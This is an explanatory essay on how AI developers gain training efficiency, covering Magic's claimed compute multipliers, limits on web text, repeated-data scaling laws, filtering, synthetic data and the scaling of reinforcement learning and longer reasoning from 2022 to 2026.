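In September 2026, Magic reported a far larger gain. It matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the training compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then trained a second model with ten times as much compute as the first, for about $4 million. This model had a lower loss than every open base model Magic tested.

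Magic trained models of increasing size with its own recipe and fitted a scaling law to their losses in bits per byte. It then measured the losses of four open models on the same texts and used the scaling law to calculate how much compute its recipe would need to match each model's loss.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29× | 48× | 31× | 47× |
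| Recent research papers | 24× | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72× | 127× | 58× | 15× |

Magic attributes the result to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation, whose gains multiplied. If each change gave a 10% gain, 41 of them would give a factor of 50. Magic's early attempts to train larger models kept failing, and the team stresses that before looking for these gains it had to fix bugs, find rules for scaling its settings and make low-precision training as good as FP32.

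The company took sensible precautions against biasing the results in its own favor. The test code came from its own private codebase and from codebases it had acquired from other startups. It removed test documents that shared a passage of 96 characters with its training data or resembled it too closely. It also extracted the test text with different software from the one it used for training, because models can learn the quirks of the extraction software. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the losses of the open models.

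Even so, the multiplier reflects both better learning and a closer match between the training data and the test. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers, but 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. A model trained on a larger share of computer science will predict such papers better, even if it learns no more from each operation. A developer that chooses both the training data and the test can gain a large advantage this way, even if no test material leaks into the training data.

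Small differences in loss also greatly change these multipliers. On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 bits per byte. Magic's two largest models scored 0.202 and 0.194, although the second used ten times as much compute as the first. If DeepSeek's model had scored 0.198, only 2% better, its multiplier would have been about 15 instead of 48. Unfamiliar formatting could plausibly raise a model's loss by that much.

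Kimi K3 wrote the solutions in the mathematical reasoning test, so a model's score depends on both how well it predicts K3's writing style and how well it understands the mathematics. This may be one reason the multipliers on this test range from 15 to 127.

The open models were also overtrained. Kimi K2 was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, while Microsoft considers 100 to 200 close to optimal for its own MoE models. But overtraining probably explains little of the gap. In the earlier example based on the Chinchilla formula, training at five times the best ratio used only 26% more compute.

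The comparison with older models matters more. If K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, Magic's advantages over K3 are only between 12-fold and 23-fold. Magic also cites a 3.3-fold gain over K2 for Meta's Muse Spark, which would make its advantages over Muse Spark between 9-fold and 18-fold. These figures fit the "more than 10x" in the report's title better than the headline factor of 50, though they assume that gains measured by different companies on different texts can be divided by one another. An outside group could settle much of the uncertainty by measuring the loss of Magic's model on texts that Magic did not choose.

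## Learning more from each token as data runs short, 2022 to 2026

Compute multipliers such as Magic's don't measure how much text a recipe needs. The method from Nous Research, for example, saved compute but used nearly twice as much text. A developer with plenty of compute and little new text would want a recipe that uses many more operations to learn more from the same tokens.

### Demand and supply

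Under the Chinchilla law, the optimal amount of training text grows roughly as the square root of compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year pretraining compute grows fourfold while web text grows by 3%. Fourfold growth in compute would double the optimal amount of text every year.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply would last. Common Crawl, the archive of web pages behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The web pages that search engines index hold about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, developers can train on perhaps 10% to 40% of web text without making the model much worse, but they can train on it several times. With both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the effective stock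 at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The median estimate was 2028, with a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtraining would bring the date forward by about a year. Hiring writers would hardly help, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and training on them would gravely violate users' privacy.

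Good text runs short sooner than text in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the example of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset with 3.8 trillion tokens. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio.

Researchers therefore began to treat text as the scarce resource. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls compute "effectively unbounded", because developers can add chips or train for longer. That is an exaggeration, but the view that compute is easier to get than text explains why many of the experiments below use thousands of times more compute than is optimal under the Chinchilla law.

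### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to go through it again. Each full pass is an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

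D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15. For small R, D′ is almost U × (1 + R), as if every repeat were fresh text. D′ never exceeds about 16U, however large R becomes.

| Epochs | Effective fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
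|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 U | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 0.63 |
| 100 | 16.0 U | 0.15 |

Training on the same data for up to four epochs works almost as well as training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion new tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could replace up to half of the English text without lowering scores on language tasks. A developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it four times, which would give eight times as many useful tokens.

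The 2023 formula can't describe a run in which more training does harm. Loss rose partway through some of the runs with many epochs, and the team left most of these out of the fit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided this by measuring the value of repeats directly. For each model trained on repeated text, they looked up how much fresh text a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. About a quarter of the runs they could check ended up worse than a single epoch on the same text.

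A token in the second epoch was still worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after this many epochs, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, so overtrained models tolerate more repetition.

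Earlier studies had disagreed about whether repeated text harms larger models more, though each side was right about its own experiments. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on R × N/U, the number of extra epochs multiplied by the number of parameters per unique token. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. On web pages, the best number hardly changed when unique text grew in proportion to model size.

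The order of repetition matters too. Repeating each chunk of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset several times. Code could also be repeated fewer times than books before the repetition did harm.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the same R × N/U. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predicted best choice is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs under the 2023 formula, but one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs under the most detailed version of the new law. When each model was trained this way, the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3.

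These results come from dense models, but most leading models are mixtures of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit to repeated text more than dense models do, and lose their advantage over them as repetition increases. One plausible reason is that they have many more parameters for each unique token.

### Thousands of times more compute on 200 million tokens

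Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, so they had enough compute to train models 140 times larger than the optimal size under the Chinchilla law for that much data.

The baseline was the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually cause overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training text and its loss on new text rises even as its loss on the training text keeps falling. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the recipe could reach was about 3.75.

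The remedy was much stronger weight decay. A pattern that appears throughout the text can keep overcoming the pull towards zero, whereas a detail from a single passage has a harder time. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion, more than 30 times the usual setting. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs tuned together, loss fell steadily as models grew:

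L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size halves its distance from 3.43, while in the Chinchilla formula it cuts the penalty for limited size by only about a fifth. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is within about 0.04 of the limit, so a larger model would gain little with this recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* supports the diagnosis. In its experiments, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

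Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text, with different starting values and a different order of documents. They averaged the models' raw scores for each candidate token and converted the averages to probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that the same text can often be predicted from several different clues. A single model tends to learn only some of these clues, and separately trained models learn different ones.

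An ensemble works best when each member trains for about twice as many epochs as is best for a single model, with half the weight decay. Each member then overfits more on its own, but their averaged predictions improve.

To express these gains as data efficiency, the team measured the standard recipe's best loss with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, fitted a curve to the results, and calculated from it how much text that recipe would need to match each new loss.

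| Recipe | Estimated limit of loss | Data efficiency at the limit | Best result actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× (one 1.4-billion model) |
| Ensemble with strong weight decay | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× (five 1.4-billion models) |

The figure of 5.17 assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, so 3.75 is the safer number. Even reaching 3.75 takes so much compute that the ensemble is very inefficient by the usual measure. If each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, as the rule above implies, they used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP together. A compute-optimal model would make one pass through 200 million tokens with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 11,000 times less.

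An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed with distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original and generated text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the distilled model 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size 3.57. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

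More surprisingly, a single model could teach a second model of the same size and design to outperform the first. The second model reached about 3.43, the estimated limit for one infinitely large model. Other researchers had found that models can get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, but mixing in the original text prevented that here.

The team also tested these ideas on a practical problem, training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. A combination of eight models, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The paper counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But almost four points of the improvement came from using smaller batches, which might have helped the 73-billion-token run as well. Stronger weight decay did not help.

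It is still uncertain whether such gains would hold at the scale of frontier models. The fitted curves for the three recipes have nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, which implies that the gain in data efficiency stays constant as datasets grow. But the curves only cover datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1's base model on nearly 20,000 times as many.

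### Diffusion models on repeated text

Masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model, seemed to learn even more from repeated data. Such a model learns by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all, and predicting them from the visible tokens on both sides, rather than by predicting the next token. To write text, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps.

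Earlier studies had found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as standard ones to reach the same loss, but those studies used each token only once. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. The standard models were ahead at first, then began to overfit, and the diffusion models overtook them. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model trained for 50 epochs. The best diffusion model trained for 500, the most the team reported for that dataset, and showed no sign of overfitting. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 15 for standard ones.

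Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to hiding tokens at random. Each time a passage repeats, the model has to predict different missing tokens from different context, so repeated text works almost like new text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also concludes that diffusion models learn more from each unique token when data must be repeated. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a small test on simple children's stories in which a standard model began to overfit after fewer than five epochs, while a diffusion model was still improving after more than six.

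The standard models in Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison had a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too weak for repeated data. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether standard models could catch up with diffusion models if given more suitable settings. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. One standard model predicted the next token as usual, but with some input tokens randomly hidden. Another used dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training.

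| Model | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.83% |
| Standard, with random hiding of input tokens | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Standard, weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Standard, 10% dropout in the feed-forward network | 51.30% |

Hiding input tokens accounts for nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and ordinary protection against overfitting works even better. The diffusion model used the default weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of model would perform better if researchers tuned both carefully. But it removes most of the reason to think diffusion models are the better choice when data is scarce.

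### Better data or better models?

Developers have also improved the training text itself. In the essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in data and in models. They took one public training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They also took a public collection of text for each year, from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens) to UltraFineWeb, a large collection of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful.

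They trained models with different combinations of recipes and data collections, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing losses would have favored whichever collection most resembled the test text. They then calculated compute multipliers for the newer recipes and collections.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

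*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued a year earlier that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, although it also cited signs that new optimizers and network designs were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI likewise thinks that better data might account for most software progress.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Large ones may still learn from the useful parts of a dataset that contains plenty of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on dozens of times. Many improvements to models help mainly at large scale or with long texts. The experiment could not measure these benefits, which helps explain why its yearly gain is about half the threefold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues.

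The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which includes research papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these English questions, but a programming test would probably have ranked the collections differently. I trust the direction of the result for small models more than the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7.

### Filtering against quantity

Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models can cope with low-quality text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version for varying numbers of epochs, tuned weight decay, and measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text.

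Training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low but the best when there was enough of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, while the smallest, with 15 million, showed no sign of doing so.

Even deliberate junk did little lasting harm to large models. The team added documents with their words in random order, in some cases more than twice as much text as the original sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, because shuffled documents still show which words occur together. False statements would be more dangerous, since a model trained on many pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France may learn the error. But in a small check of Common Crawl pages on four subjects, pages that supported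 the correct answer to an exam question were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

The compute needed to make filtering unnecessary rises steeply with the amount of text. A model with a billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on one of the filtered versions after about one epoch with 670 million tokens, but only after ten epochs with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would require about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for the largest known pretraining runs. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level in about five and a half years.

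Until then, some filtering should help. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that a German model with 350 million parameters did better when it trained repeatedly on a small, high-quality selection than when it trained on random text without repetition. A model with a billion parameters gained even more from further repetition of the same selection. This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered text worked better only after models had trained far beyond the usual amount for its size.

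In the experiments of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, using all the unfiltered text once was better than repeating strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either. The best strictness depends on how much compute a developer has for each available token, so a filter that looks excellent in small tests will often be too strict for the full run.

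### Synthetic text

Developers can also use spare compute to write more training text. At first they mostly asked a large model to produce textbooks or articles from scratch. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a method that needs less compute, in which a small model rewrites web pages in forms such as questions and answers or clear explanations. The facts come from the page, so the small model doesn't need to know them, and the new text keeps the variety of the web. Moonshot and xAI have used substantial compute to rewrite text, and OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

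Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the most extensive public test, covering more than 1,000 models. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. But with a large amount of training data, models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training only on textbook-style synthetic text gave a notably higher loss in many subjects. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

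These findings fit the distillation experiments of Kim and colleagues, in which generated text helped when mixed with the original. They also suggest that rewriting can extend a supply of human text but can't replace it. A 30% share of rewritten text adds about 43% to the original text, much less than four epochs of repetition would, so the large speed-up must come mainly from the content of the rewritten text, not its quantity.

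Meta found no consistent benefit from using models with more than about 8 billion parameters to write synthetic data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the instructions, the writing model and the source pages separately, then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Generating the text also uses compute. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token it generates, so 486 billion tokens would take at least 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute needed to process the input pages. That is two thirds of the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. It is small compared with the compute for a frontier training run, and a developer can use the same text to train many models.

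## Reinforcement learning and thinking time, 2024 to 2026

Human text may run short, but a model can also learn from its own attempts at problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), a pretrained model tries a task, a program grades the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Before answering, the model writes out its working, called a chain of thought. A longer chain of thought uses more compute and often gives a better answer.

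Most methods have the model try each problem several times and compare each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a right attempt earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

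### What a logarithmic axis hides

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used. One chart plotted o1's accuracy against the compute used for RL, and another plotted it against the compute used for answering. In both, the points rose in roughly a straight line.

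The compute axes were logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reads the answering chart as a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, or about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If the first 30 points take compute from 1 unit to 10, the next 30 take it from 10 to 100, so the second gain needs ten times as much extra compute as the first.

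In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord points out that running a model thousands of times and keeping the best answer also produces steady gains on a logarithmic axis, so o1's charts are weak evidence of efficient reasoning.

The axis can also make two models look closer in cost than they are. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, while o1 scored 32%. But that version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as the cheapest version of o1, and it cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that a person would solve for $3. Ord assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, which would close the gap in five years. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman later measured, the gap would close in less than three.

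### One bit per attempt

RL gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. That provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If a software task takes a million tokens, the difference is about 3 million times.

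A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and to 0.08 bits at 1%, because failure becomes more predictable.

Ord describes these as limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it does learn. Some information is also more useful than other information. Knowing that an approach solved a problem nearly always helps with that kind of problem, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely helps. Partial credit could provide more than one bit, though *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that models that grade intermediate steps require additional compute.

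Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, found evidence that much of the compute in RL goes into discovering better answers rather than learning from them. They ran RL on a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps and saved every attempt. They then trained the original model to imitate only the attempts from the last step, 0.1% of the total, without labeling which were right and which were wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, this narrowed the original model's gap to the RL model from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. A smaller model needed the attempts from the last 50 steps to get equally close on school mathematics.

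The result fits Ord's argument. In RL, a model learns at most one bit from the grade on each attempt, but once it has learned to write good attempts, another model can learn from every token in them. The first model has to find those good attempts through RL, and that search seems to take much of the compute. This also helps explain why followers need so little compute to catch up.

### Large gains from a small start

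Early RL runs used much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open model about as good as o1, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, or 20% of the compute for its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was under 0.01%, although it had first learned from o3-mini's chains of thought. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%.

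RL also taught models to make good use of much longer chains of thought. Ord compares two Claude models and attributes most of the improvement to chains about 30 times longer, and a smaller part to better reasoning at a fixed length.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the combined gain from RL and longer thinking as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the central estimate was tenfold, with a range from 1- to 100-fold. For the Claude models, RL and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly threefold. This split probably overstates RL's contribution, because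 the newer Claude wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with extended thinking turned off.

Ord suspects that RL improves models narrowly, in the subjects developers choose to train on. This has some support, since reasoning models barely improved on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. But only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the share of ordinary tasks that saw no improvement may well be higher.

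### Does RL scale poorly?

In o1's RL chart, 100 times the compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the answering chart. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute but only 100 times the answering compute. The 10,000 figure depends on how one reads the chart. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,000. In a later OpenAI chart, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,000.

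OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matches o1's performance with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this supports the pattern only if OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold again, which is Ord's guess.

Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, further gains from RL require large increases in total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would then multiply total training compute by 5.5. By Ord's rough estimate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much RL compute, which is impossible. Ord expected further progress to depend mainly on longer and more expensive answers.

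Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on a task that a model can already sometimes solve. But it calls the evidence on RL thin, because the data are a few points from charts with missing labels. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. A recipe that doubled the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

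Expensive answers also get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million for about the same score. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord wrote. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose from 154 in November 2025 to 166 in mid-September 2026, a rate of more than 14 points a year. Better pretraining and RL recipes may account for much of this, so Ord could still be right about the slope for a fixed recipe. But the forecast that RL was close to its practical limit looks too pessimistic.

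### The ceiling and the speed

The straight lines in these charts are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained on mathematics problems, and the team held back 1,000 of them as a test. Every 100 steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times. This formula fitted the success rate R:

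R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A better recipe can raise the ceiling or reach it sooner. The table compares two imaginary recipes that both start at 30%, with B = 2. The fast one reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours and the slow one at 2,500.

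| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Fast recipe, ceiling 52% | Slow recipe, ceiling 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 48% | 42% |
| 4,000 | 51% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 60% |

A developer who tested both recipes for 2,000 hours would choose the wrong one. A compute multiplier also can't be calculated above 52%, because the fast recipe never exceeds that level.

Calculating the final layer in FP32 raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, the largest change. RL uses one program to generate attempts and another to train on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The higher precision reduced this mismatch. Larger batches and longer chains of thought also raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute.

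Other changes mainly affected speed. In one, the chips that generate attempts keep working while other chips update the model. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so this counts as an efficiency gain, although much of it comes from less idle time rather than fewer operations.

The distinction between raising the ceiling and speeding up learning is less clear in practice than in the formula. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions had nearly the same ceiling but learned at different speeds. Even the FP32 fix made little difference to the smaller model in this test, though it still helped the larger one.

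The team tested the law by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and predicting the next 50,000. The run followed the prediction closely. This is good evidence that RL can be predictable, but the extrapolation only doubled the compute, far less than the 190-fold step to Chinchilla.

### How to spend an RL budget

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated much further, though in two video games and with far smaller networks. Average scores were hard to predict because the rewards came in irregular steps, so the team had pairs of trained players attempt the same levels, counted how often each scored higher, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 224 to 241 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The trends held at up to 100 times the compute, and the resulting player set a record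 in one of the games, Craftax.

The best network size grew with compute (C) as about C^0.44, close to the Chinchilla result. But in part of the Craftax range, the best size fell as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

For language models, an RL budget is the number of problems in each batch, times the number of attempts at each problem, times the number of updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the budget and then levels off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when the team tried 2,048.

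Many attempts can help on hard problems because the model learns nothing without a success. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, 64 have a 47% chance, and 512 have a 99% chance. On easy problems, extra attempts made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from the number of attempts, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed.

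Choosing problems well also saves compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) cut the attempts needed to train one model from 716,000 to 304,000 and slightly improved its scores. The saving ranged from 1.6-fold to 2.7-fold across five models.

A developer also has to divide compute between pretraining and RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, which let them do many complete training runs. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL.

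Pretraining and RL therefore complement each other. At small budgets, almost all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL works badly on a weak model. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In a check with a language model trained on mathematical text, RL also produced larger gains after longer pretraining.

RL mostly raised the chance that a single attempt was right. For larger models, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right hardly changed. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened moves that the model already favored, but on hard ones it sometimes led the model to make correct moves that it had almost never made before.

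### Training longer or thinking longer

A developer can reach the same level of ability by using more compute in training or more compute per answer. In 2023, before reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated how much of one could replace the other for several techniques. On most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. On tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing code with automatic tests, 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

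Whether it takes less total compute to train a model more or to let it think longer depends on how many answers people want. Suppose the earlier model, with 96 billion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Another model reaches the same quality with a tenth of the training compute but uses 30 times as much compute per answer. It needs 9 × 10²³ fewer FLOP for training and an extra 5.6 × 10¹⁵ for each answer, so after about 160 million answers it has used more compute in total. A popular chatbot could pass that number quickly, while a laboratory that used the model only for its own research might never reach it.

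### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record-setting models among 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3- to 3.1-fold. Two lines fitted better than one in most resampled datasets, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve.

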